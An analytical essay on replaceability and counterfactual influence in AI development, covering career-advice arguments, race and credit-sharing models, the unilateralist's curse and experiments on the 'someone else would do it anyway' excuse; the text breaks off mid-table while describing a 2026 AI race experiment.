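# Replaceability and the influence of single actors on advanced AI

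## What it means for an actor in AI to be replaceable

Replaceability is the degree to which others would do what an actor does if that actor did not. Much of the writing on it comes from career advice, where the usual example is a surgeon. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, an essay from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their work, describes a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the post and operated on many of the same patients, so her choice of career saved fewer than 100 lives.

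It is hard to know how many fewer. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) uses ten as an illustration, which makes the surgeon's true impact 10% of her apparent impact. Todd, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, calls this ratio the replaceability factor. The name is misleading, as Koehler noticed immediately, because the factor rises as the surgeon becomes harder to replace, from zero if anybody could replace her to 100% if nobody could.

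In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, Greg Lewis, a doctor, tried to estimate how many lives a doctor in Britain saves. Dividing medicine's whole contribution to health by the number of doctors gave about 70 lives per career. Lewis then estimated what one more doctor adds in a country that already has 300 per 100,000 people, and the figure fell to seven. Controlling for wealth, education and other causes of good health roughly halved it. It fell to one or two after he shared the credit with nurses and other staff and allowed for medical schools filling the same number of places whoever applies.

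In an earlier version of the example, from the blogger jefftk's *Replaceability* (2012), a surgeon retires at 47 and her colleagues save all 2,000 patients she would have gone on to save. In Lewis's account of leaving practice, however, the remaining doctors took over his most important work and dropped the least important of their own, so patients did lose something, but much less than his old caseload would suggest.

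The same subtraction applies to organisations that build or govern AI. An actor's counterfactual influence is the actual outcome minus the outcome if a substitute had taken the actor's place. The substitute is whichever organisation would fill the gap, working at its own speed and with its own practices.

The debate centres on frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024), 80,000 Hours put OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic in this group and expected that others might join. These labs need large amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) includes chips, software and data centres in the term. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained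 parameters anyone can download and run. If one lab withholds a model, the substitute may therefore come from a rival company or from anyone with a downloaded model of similar ability and enough compute to run it.

### Timing and character

Suppose Lab A is about to build a system that can plan and run chemistry experiments unaided, and would check every user's identity before allowing work on dangerous compounds. Lab A withdraws, and five months later Lab B reaches the same capability but checks nobody. Lab A's influence includes a timing effect of five months and a character effect, which is the identity checks that Lab B omits. Someone who cares only about when the capability arrives would call Lab A almost fully replaceable, while someone worried about poisonings would not.

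Even this simple case rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that Lab B's practice replaces Lab A's. If both labs sell their systems, a customer whom Lab A refuses can go to Lab B, so Lab A's checks keep dangerous work out of reach only during its five-month lead. The checks do more if Lab A attracts most of the customers or if Lab B copies the checks. Labs do seem to copy each other in this way. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules for releasing models safely, appears to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar documents within a year.

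The other assumption is that the observed five-month lag equals the delay that Lab A's absence would have caused. A lag measured while both labs are running already reflects whatever Lab B learned from Lab A. Lab B might have needed longer without Lab A to imitate, or less time if it had hired Lab A's former staff.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, justifies its existence by its character effect. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its work a "calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to less careful developers. This argument depends on powerful AI coming regardless. If one more lab at the frontier also makes powerful AI arrive sooner, the earlier arrival has to be weighed against the better safeguards.

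A delay's length also doesn't determine whether it is good. In its review, 80,000 Hours worries mainly that faster progress leaves everyone less time to reduce the risks. But it also acknowledges that compute could keep accumulating during a pause, which would make progress more abrupt once it resumed, and that a careful lab in the lead might keep less careful ones out.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

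Comparing a five-month delay with a lasting difference in safeguards takes a common scale. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, propose one. Take a feature of the world, such as the availability of a treatment, and an event that affects how long the feature lasts. Let *T* be the feature's duration given the event, Δ*T* the part of that duration due to the event, and Δ*V* the value the event adds. Then:

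- significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*
- persistence = *T*
- contingency = Δ*T* / *T*

Multiplying the three terms gives Δ*V*. Significance is the average value per unit of the extra time. Contingency is the share of the feature's lifetime that depends on the event. It is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if the event makes no difference to how long the feature lasts.

The paper works through a feature whose value doubles each period:

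| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value while present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Present without the event | no | yes | yes | no |
| Present with the event | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Persistence is 4, contingency is 2/4, and significance is (1 + 8)/2, or 4.5. Their product is 9, which equals what periods 1 and 4 together contribute.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* gives examples near both ends of the contingency scale. If Charlotte Brontë had not written *Jane Eyre*, nobody would have written that novel. The extinction of the glyptodonts, armoured mammals that died out about 12,000 years ago, probably depended little on the hunters who killed the last of them, because other hunters would have done it later. An event that would have happened anyway scores low because a substitute would have brought about the same result for nearly as long.

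An actor's contribution can have low contingency and still make a large difference. 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?* gives the example of David Nalin, who showed that cholera patients could drink a salt and glucose solution that doctors had been giving by tube or drip. The treatment has saved more than 50 million lives, or about 1.25 million a year over 40 years. Suppose that without Nalin someone else would have made the discovery five months later. Contingency is then 5 months out of 480, or about 1%. Multiplying 1.25 million lives a year by 40 years and by 1% gives roughly 500,000 lives, compared with about three for an ordinary British doctor's whole career. The 40 years cancel out, so the estimate is the number of lives saved per month multiplied by five. The five months are a guess, and 80,000 Hours warns that the result could be wrong by a factor of ten.

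The timing of a delay also matters. Karl Landsteiner's discovery of blood groups made safe transfusion possible early in the twentieth century, but most of the lives it saved came after about 1955. 80,000 Hours concedes that making the discovery sooner may therefore have changed little, since a gap of a year or two could have closed long before transfusion became common. Similarly, the effect of a lab's five-month lead depends on how much of the gap between what happens with the lab and what would have happened without it remains when the systems do most of their good or harm.

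Character effects fit the framework less neatly. MacAskill and colleagues say that their definitions make most intuitive sense when an event makes a feature last longer without changing its value during the time it would have existed anyway. Better safeguards on a technology that was coming regardless change its value but not how long it exists. One remedy is to use their alternative version, which measures contingency as the share of total value, instead of duration, that depends on the event. Another is to treat the safeguards as a separate feature.

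In the invented case, suppose Lab A stays and identity checks become standard across the industry for ten years. Without Lab A, the industry would have adopted them four years later, so the contingency of the checks is 40%. Lab B would have supplied the capability after five months, so the capability's contingency over the same ten years is about 4%. A lab can therefore have considerable influence on how people use a technology even if it has almost none on whether the technology exists.

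Uncertainty about the substitute raises the figures. If there is a 90% chance that Lab B follows after five months and a 10% chance that nobody follows within the ten years, the expected delay is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 120, or 16.5 months, more than three times the most likely delay. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues define contingency as the expected extra time divided by the expected total time. They caution that averaging each factor separately and then multiplying will usually give a wrong answer. Considering only the most likely substitute tends to understate an actor's influence when there is a real chance of no substitute.

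### Why the argument lost ground

80,000 Hours apologised for having sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and for having used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It feared that it had put some people off useful work. The surgeon example shows only that true impact is smaller than apparent impact, not how much smaller. A job that appears to do great harm may still do great harm even if correcting for replaceability halves the estimate.

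A skilled post can stay empty when the first choice declines it. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that many firms have no fixed number of posts. He gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which he says hires everyone it finds who is good enough. When someone turns down a job at such a firm, it has one fewer worker than it would have had.

A commenter named Paul replied under Kuhn's essay that firms raise their hiring standards as more people enter a field, which cancels part of a new recruit's contribution. On that view, one more willing worker adds between zero and one worker to the field. Todd, in the same discussion, suggested 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the elasticities of supply and demand. Kuhn also argued that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out the counterfactual cleanly. Paul agreed that it is opaque but denied that this favours assuming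 one whole extra worker. He seems right, and the opacity doesn't favour assuming zero either.

A substitute, if one exists, may be worse at the job. Todd thinks the best candidate could plausibly achieve twice as much as the next, in which case even a guaranteed replacement would reduce the best candidate's impact by only half. When the best candidate takes the job, the runner-up also becomes free to do something else. If the runner-up shares the best candidate's aims, the cause gains a worker elsewhere, who may displace someone in turn, and this chain can continue through several jobs. Koehler objected that the chain does little good when good posts are scarce, because the runner-up may find nothing comparable.

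Most moral theories that look beyond consequences forbid injuring someone even if another person is about to do it anyway. 80,000 Hours gives the example of shooting a man just before a hitman does. In its review of jobs at frontier AI companies, the organisation called the appeal to replaceability "not that strong". It cited this moral point and the companies' high pay and quick hiring, which suggest that they are short of talent.

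These objections are about people competing for a post, and they apply only partly to whole labs. A lab that closes leaves no vacancy, because its rivals were already working on the same problem, so the objection that a post might stay empty is weaker for any capability that several labs are close to reaching. The point about displaced workers is stronger for labs, because a closing lab releases hundreds of researchers and a great deal of compute, and some of both may go to the lab that takes its place.

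### Labs, governments, funders and researchers

Labs, funders, researchers and governments each have a different kind of substitute. A lab's is usually another lab, a researcher's is a colleague or a competing team, and a funder's is another donor or investor. The *Replaceability* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, discusses whether someone else would have filled a charity's funding gap. No other body can make law for a government's territory, so its policy has to be compared with the one that it or its successor would otherwise have adopted, and with what other states would have done in response.

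Bengio and colleagues write that the path of general-purpose AI "is not fixed" and that the choices of developers, governments, institutions and communities will shape it. These actors can shape it together even if each one is replaceable.

In some areas of AI research, the missing comparison can be observed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. It also defines a model's marginal risk as the risk that its release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Nobody can run an uplift study on a company or a government, because we can't observe the same history without it. Researchers have to infer what would have happened from models, experiments, earlier discoveries, the speed at which rivals catch up, and the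 few occasions on which someone stepped back. They have only a handful of cases for frontier labs, whereas Lewis had data from about 200 countries on a profession with hundreds of thousands of members, and his estimate still fell from 70 lives to one or two as he corrected it.

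## Models of what changes when one competitor drops out

Todd's range of 0.2 to 0.8 for what one more willing worker adds to a field depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage of workers who leave the field after the same fall. When one more person offers to work, wages drop slightly. Employers create some posts in proportion to *d*, and some other workers leave in proportion to *s*, until the new posts and the departures together make room for one person. Employment therefore rises by

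*d* / (*d* + *s*)

of a worker. With *d* = 1 and *s* = 2 that is a third. Of every three newcomers, one fills a post that would not have existed and two take the place of people who go elsewhere.

In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, O'Keeffe-O'Dononvan (2014) gets matching results from supply and demand curves. If supply and demand are equally elastic, each person who enters a field adds half a worker to it. A new entrant probably adds less than half a worker in banking and consultancy, because staff there can easily move to other industries, and perhaps between a half and one in charities, because staff strongly want to work there. The formula doesn't apply to capped professions such as British medical training, where a newcomer adds nothing, or to employers like Jane Street, where each recruit adds almost a whole worker.

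O'Keeffe-O'Donovan argues that even if no employer notices a single extra worker, one worker has on average a thousandth of the effect that 1,000 would have on hiring. A bigger problem is that economists hardly know the elasticities. The article cites one estimate of 1.3 to 3.8 for the supply of nurses to a single hospital, and a later one of 0.1. If *d* = 1, a new nurse raises the number of nurses employed by 0.2 to 0.4 under the earlier estimate and by 0.9 under the later one.

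### A race between equal labs

Counting workers doesn't tell us when a capability arrives. For that, the simplest model is a race in which success is a matter of luck. Suppose *N* labs pursue the same capability, and each succeeds at a constant rate of *λ* per year, however long it has already been trying. Together they succeed at a rate of *Nλ*, so the expected wait for the first success is *T* = 1/(*Nλ*). If one lab leaves, the expected wait becomes 1/((*N* − 1)*λ*), which equals *NT*/(*N* − 1). Subtracting *T* gives the delay:

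*T* / (*N* − 1)

With five labs and an expected wait of four years, losing one lab costs one year.

This assumes that the lab's staff and compute vanish with it. If a share *r* of them moves to its rivals and works as well there, the combined rate after the exit is (*N* − 1 + *r*)*λ*, and the delay shrinks to

*T*(1 − *r*) / (*N* − 1 + *r*)

With *r* = 0.8, the one-year delay falls to two months.

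The one-year delay is an average of two very different outcomes. If nothing moves from the departing lab to its rivals, there is a four-in-five chance that another lab would have come first anyway, so the exit causes no delay. Otherwise, the exit causes an average delay of five years, because the four remaining labs have constant rates of success and are no closer to succeeding than when they began. One-fifth of five years gives the one-year average.

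The departing lab also had a one-in-five chance of building the first system, and that chance passes to its rivals. Suppose its system would carry a 5% risk of a serious accident and any rival's would carry 15%. The overall risk is then 13% with the lab in the race and 15% without it. This difference doesn't depend on whether the delay is two months or a year, unless staff who move to rivals take their old lab's practices with them. So a lab can greatly affect the character of the first system while having little effect on its timing.

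### Leaders, copying and chips

Labs differ in how likely they are to be first. If a lab has probability *p* of being first, its exit delays the first success by *Tp*/(1 − *p*), again assuming that nothing moves to rivals. With the same four-year wait, losing a lab with a 50% chance delays it by four years, and losing one with a 5% chance delays it by two and a half months.

The constant rate is the weakest assumption. It implies that in the five-lab race the runner-up finishes five years after the winner on average, but the gaps researchers have measured between leading labs are usually months. If progress instead accumulates steadily, removing the leading lab delays the finish by its lead over the second lab, and removing any other lab causes no delay. Much of frontier AI probably fits this model better than the constant-rate one, because labs are scaling up methods they already know, although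 a new idea could still come from a lab that is behind.

Unlike runners on a track, labs copy each other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how a lagging developer can train its own model on the outputs of a leader's model (distillation) or steal the leader's model. They judge that no leading lab could soon protect itself against theft by a well-resourced state. If the leader drops out, the developers behind it lose a model they could have distilled or stolen.

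Such gains to rivals are called spillovers, and the race model can include them. If each lab's rate rises by a quarter of *λ* for every other lab at work, five labs succeed at a combined rate of 10*λ* and four at 7*λ*. If the expected wait with five labs is still four years, losing one lengthens it by about 21 months, compared with 12 months without spillovers.

Shared hardware has the opposite effect. When a lab stops buying chips, the price falls, other labs buy more, and chipmakers produce less. By the same algebra as for workers, rivals end up with *d*/(*d* + *s*) of the chips the lab would have bought, where *d* is now the rivals' elasticity of demand and *s* is the chipmakers' elasticity of supply. In the short run, factories may sell everything they can make at any likely price, so *s* would be close to zero and rivals would get nearly all the chips. If the five labs had been duplicating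 one another's work, concentrating the chips in four labs could even make the capability arrive sooner.

### How rivals react

Rivals may also become more or less careful when a competitor leaves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this possibility. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety does. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, if they don't care who succeeds, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

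Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *e* times the safety level more than losing. The cost is *ε*/*n*, the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the one-in-*n* chance that it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is

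1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, five teams run a 60% risk and four run a 50% risk. The exit makes the world safer even though the departing team was no more reckless than the others.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. It then matters who leaves. Take three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and let *e* = 1:

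| Team that leaves | Lead of the team in front | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 80% |
| First | 0.4 | 60% |
| Second | 0.6 | 40% |
| Third | 0.2 | 80% |

A competitor's exit can also increase the risk of a disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a risk of about 0.5% for five teams and 2.1% for two.

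In the model, a team's competitive position entirely determines its safety level, so the model cannot represent a lab that keeps its safeguards whatever its rivals do. The model also assumes that teams calculate their best replies correctly. Experiments with people playing race games give some idea of how closely real players match this assumption.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the view that a country, typically the United States, should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. On that view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They argue that supporters of this view underestimate the risks of racing and overestimate the benefits of winning, so they revise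 the payoffs. Each side now gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Racing alone now gains nothing, but against a rival that is sure to race, racing still yields a payoff of 1 and holding back yields 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do in that case because they think it is unrealistic: "No actor is guaranteed to race." They argue that a country that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary, while one that holds back can still use deterrence or offer to cooperate.

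A short calculation shows how much their case depends on this reaction. Suppose the rival races with probability *q* if the country races and *q*′ if it holds back. Racing is worth 3 − 2*q* and holding back is worth 3 − 3*q*′, so holding back is better only if *q*′ is less than two-thirds of *q*. If the rival would otherwise race with 90% probability, restraint has to bring that below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the payoffs beyond their order, so the exact threshold means little. But with this order, restraint that had no effect on the rival would be worse than racing unless the rival was certain not to race. They acknowledge that the order itself may be wrong, because a disaster from both sides racing could be worse than losing. Restraint would then be better even against a rival that was sure to race.

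The paper doesn't estimate how strongly a rival would react. It cites signs that no all-out race was under way at the time of writing, such as modest government spending on frontier systems, researchers moving between labs and countries, and the number of open-weight frontier models. Those signs make it more plausible that rivals had not committed to a race, but they don't show that one country's restraint would have slowed another.

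Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that people can race when racing isn't in their interest. She compares AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether treasure or enemy soldiers are inside. A neighbour's haste is no evidence about what is in the horse. She is right, but a rival that misjudges its own interest will replace a competitor that drops out just as fast as one that judges it correctly. Her argument matters more for whether anyone could persuade the rival not to race.

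Even modest reactions by the remaining labs would change the earlier figures. In the five-lab race without spillovers, the one-year delay would disappear if the other four labs each sped up by a quarter after the exit, and would grow to about 19 months if they each slowed by a tenth.

### Starting and stopping

Some outcomes need only one willing actor. Once one lab has published a dangerous model's parameters, it makes little difference that the others kept theirs private. If each of *n* actors would independently go ahead with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does so is

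1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.1 and five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. Removing one actor lowers it only to 34%. If we already know that this actor would have gone ahead, its withdrawal lowers the chance from 100% to 34%. In the other 66% of cases, no other actor goes ahead, so this actor is pivotal, meaning that its choice decides the outcome given what the others do.

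Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive the formula for people who all want the common good. Each person estimates the value of an initiative with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides whether a harmful initiative goes ahead, and the more people there are, the more optimistic that person is likely to be. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each person has a 16% chance of going ahead, and with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, and rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

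The same arithmetic applies in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's agreement. If a joint pause requires all five labs and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the pause fails 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and cite vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. A lab could therefore block an agreement on its own, even if it could do almost nothing to prevent the release of a model because others would release one anyway.

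The formula holds only if the actors decide independently. Leading labs read the same research, hire from the same pool and face similar commercial pressure, so their errors are probably correlated. In the extreme case where all five always make the same decision, the chance of release is 10%, and removing one lab would not change it.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for instance by going along with a majority vote. In one version of their model, two people should each act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. They concede that history may not support this advice, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by acting alone, but add that people may remember the successes better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse"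 Is Mostly Good*, an essay in reply, emphasises this concession. Because the historical record is mixed, it is safer to use the formula to describe how little one refusal may achieve than to decide when to refuse.

### Sharing credit

Suppose two funders are each ready to pay the whole cost of starting a new lab. If either withdraws, the other pays, so neither has any counterfactual influence on whether the lab exists. But if both withdraw, there is no lab. Their individual influences therefore add up to zero, even though together they determine whether the lab exists.

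The philosopher Derek Parfit gave one answer to puzzles of this kind in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and retracted it four years later. He imagined two men who shoot a third at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither man makes the victim worse off, given what the other does. Parfit said that we should look at what the two men do together, and that each can act wrongly because he belongs to a group that does harm. On this view, the two funders share responsibility for the lab.

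In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, Parfit called this his own mistake. He had come to think that the effects of single acts were enough, provided that we judge people by what they had reason to expect. A gunman who doesn't know about the other has every reason to think that his shot will kill. Similarly, a funder who sees a 20% chance that the other will pull out can expect to add a fifth of the lab's value by committing. The puzzle fully arises only when each funder is certain that the other will commit, which is rare.

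Parfit also doubted that anyone could define the group, or measure each member's share of responsibility, without going back to the effects of single acts. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, had already objected that the total effect of a set of acts gives no easy way to assign responsibility for each act. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends the earlier view that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set that together harms people, but gives no moral weight to mere participation.

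For a funder or a lab deciding alone, Parfit's later view seems right. But the effects of single acts are a poor guide to what several actors could achieve by agreement. In the five-lab race, one exit lengthens the expected wait by a year, so adding the separate estimates for four labs gives a delay of four years. If four labs left together and none of their resources moved to the fifth, the expected wait would rise from four years to 20, a delay of 16 years. Parfit's draft is consistent with this, since it allows that each person may have done the best he could given the others' choices while the group did worse than it could have.

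The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, gives each participant a definite share. If participants arrive one at a time, a participant's Shapley value is the amount they add on arrival, averaged over every possible order of arrival. When either of two funders could pay for a lab alone, the first to arrive adds the whole lab and the second adds nothing, so each gets a half share.

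In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that people should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual influence. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for inventing calculus, whereas counterfactual reasoning gives both zero. Sempere also imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it, together causing ten million units of harm. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway, but each one's Shapley value is still one million units of harm.

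Counterfactual reasoning can also trap people in a bad outcome. In an example that Sempere borrows, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A large project that needs both donations yields 15 units, and two smaller projects that need one donation each yield 10 units apiece. If both give to the large project, each is counterfactually responsible for all 15 units and would do worse by switching alone. But if each funded a different small project, the total would be 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the large project and 10 for a small one, so donors using Shapley values would both choose the small projects.

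The recommendation fails once somebody has committed. Suppose one funder has paid for a lab worth 10 units. A second funder can pay for the same lab again, which adds nothing, or fund a different project worth 3. A simple Shapley calculation gives the second funder half the credit for the lab, or 5 units, and so ranks the useless payment above the useful project. Treating the first payment as fixed avoids this error but makes credit depend on who paid first, which Sempere wanted to rule out.

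The shares also depend on how we count the participants. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders add 500,000 vaccinations to a government programme. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000. If it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the share drops to about 45,000, although nobody has done anything differently. The same problem arises with a frontier lab and its compute supplier, which we could count as one actor or two.

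Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept the Shapley value in principle for projects that succeed only once enough people join, but say that calculating it requires far more information than donors to aid projects ever have. For five labs, a full calculation requires estimating what would happen under each of 32 combinations, from no labs to all five.

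## Experiments on people who believe someone else would do it anyway

Race models assume that the competitors are already in the race, but each one first had to decide to take part. One common reason for taking part is that someone else would do it anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the research will continue whatever George does. If he refuses, the job will probably go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal.

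Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences alone, so they should tell George to accept the job, because his family would gain and weapons research would progress more slowly. Williams doubted this answer was right. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. On the utilitarian view, George has to set aside convictions that are central to his life because of what another chemist intends to do.

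Suppose, though, that only outcomes matter. Let *g* be the gain from taking part, *h* the harm of doing the work oneself, *s* the harm if a substitute does it, and *q* the chance that a substitute steps in. Taking part is then better when

*g* > *h* − *qs*

If the substitute would do equal harm, the right-hand side is (1 − *q*)*h*. With a 90% chance of a substitute and a harm of 100, taking part adds 10 to the expected harm, so a gain of 5 doesn't justify it. But if the substitute would do 20% more harm, the right-hand side falls to −8, and taking part is better even with no gain.

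A lot depends, then, on whether the substitute would be worse, which is easy to assert. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's Foreign Secretary, argued that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries with fewer scruples would fill the gap. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide Enron's losses as its chief financial officer, said that if he had objected, the company would have "just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

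Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discussed both this excuse and the related one that a single contribution is too small to matter. In its best-known example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 baked beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover also considered an act's side effects, which the formula above leaves out. For instance, by accepting the job, George might make weapons research look respectable to other chemists.

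### Mice and donations

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested whether people are more willing to do harm when others may do it anyway. In Bonn, 124 participants, mostly students, watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber, then each chose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse. Another 128 made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who chose the money received €10, but if even one person chose it, all eight mice died. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.

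Of those deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups (*p* = 0.04). Every group lost all its mice. Group members who thought the other seven would probably all refuse were much less likely to take the money.

The result held when the researchers replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to the charity, and a group's joint donation of €120 went ahead only if all eight members gave up their €10. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When the groups played again, knowing how the first round had ended, the figure rose by 12.5 percentage points. Repetition made almost no difference to people deciding alone.

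In a third version, group members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. About 32% of those who found the donation intact kept the money, compared with about 95% of those who found that someone had already destroyed it. Only two of 30 groups saved their donation.

People who want the money might persuade themselves that someone else will take it, so that their choice shapes their belief. To test this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 observers with no stake in the outcome to estimate the chance that seven other group members would all donate. The observers' estimates were close to the participants', so self-deception was probably not the main cause. Both groups greatly overestimated that chance, so participants who understood the odds better would have had even more reason to keep the money.

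Some people seem to want the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reports that almost a third of participants in a 2016 study by Falk and Szech, which predates the mouse experiment and has the same title, paid to make themselves less pivotal.

These games differ from George's situation because no one else can take the €10 that a group member refuses, whereas George's refusal gives his rival a job. Markets are closer to his case, because a trader who turns down a deal leaves it open to competitors.

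### Whether social norms limit the excuse

Ziegler and colleagues set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades were profitable, but the last left the buyer and seller only €0.20 to share. In one type of market, each trader could make at most three of the 15 possible trades, so anyone who held back reduced the total. In another, any trader could make all 15, so holding back made no difference if the others were willing to trade. Of the 100 participants in each type, 32% tried to make trades with tiny gains in the first and 83% did in the second.

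In the second type, 83% of participants traded, which is too many for a few unscrupulous traders to explain the result. The result was also the same in markets made up only of people with moderate concern for the donations.

The researchers ran further markets to test the effect of belief directly. Before the 13th trade, they told some traders about an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 people had been active at that point, and others about a session in which nobody had been. Those who heard about the busy session traded more. Because the researchers chose which information each trader received, this is better evidence that the belief causes the behaviour than a correlation would be.

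The traders didn't think trading was acceptable. Across the study, 841 of 1,022 participants rated taking €1 instead of making a €1.50 donation as socially inappropriate, and they disapproved of trading about equally in every type of market. These results are hard to reconcile with *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper in which Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that people did not use the "replacement excuse" when a social norm condemned the selfish act. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place.

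In a talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling (2015) suggested that a clear norm makes people focus on their own conduct, and that without one they focus on the outcome. If so, people would reason more like Williams when there is a clear norm and like utilitarians when there isn't. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) say only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse that someone else would do it anyway.

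The disagreement may have arisen because Ziegler's traders repeatedly watched others break the norm. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found that repeated play, not market trading, explained the decline in moral behaviour in an earlier mouse experiment. But repetition can't explain the gap between 32% and 83%, because both types of market ran for the same number of rounds.

The excuse can also influence people when it is plainly false. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) surveyed 2,414 people in Germany about three purchases, including a choice between a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train. For a randomly chosen fifth of participants, one choice had real consequences. Choosing the flight earned them the €25 difference in price, and choosing the train paid for an equivalent cut in carbon emissions. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight,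 someone else might. In preliminary results, this sentence increased selfish choices, especially for transport and clothing. Yet no one could replace them, because the payment for cutting emissions depended only on their own choice.

Other participants read that the seat might stay empty if they didn't take the flight. This contradicts the claim that another traveller would take the seat, but it increased selfish choices even more. Perhaps the idea that the plane would fly anyway persuaded them.

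### A race between two players

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reported on pairs of online participants who each ran an imaginary technology company. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
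|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Unsafe | 2.4 points | 2 points |

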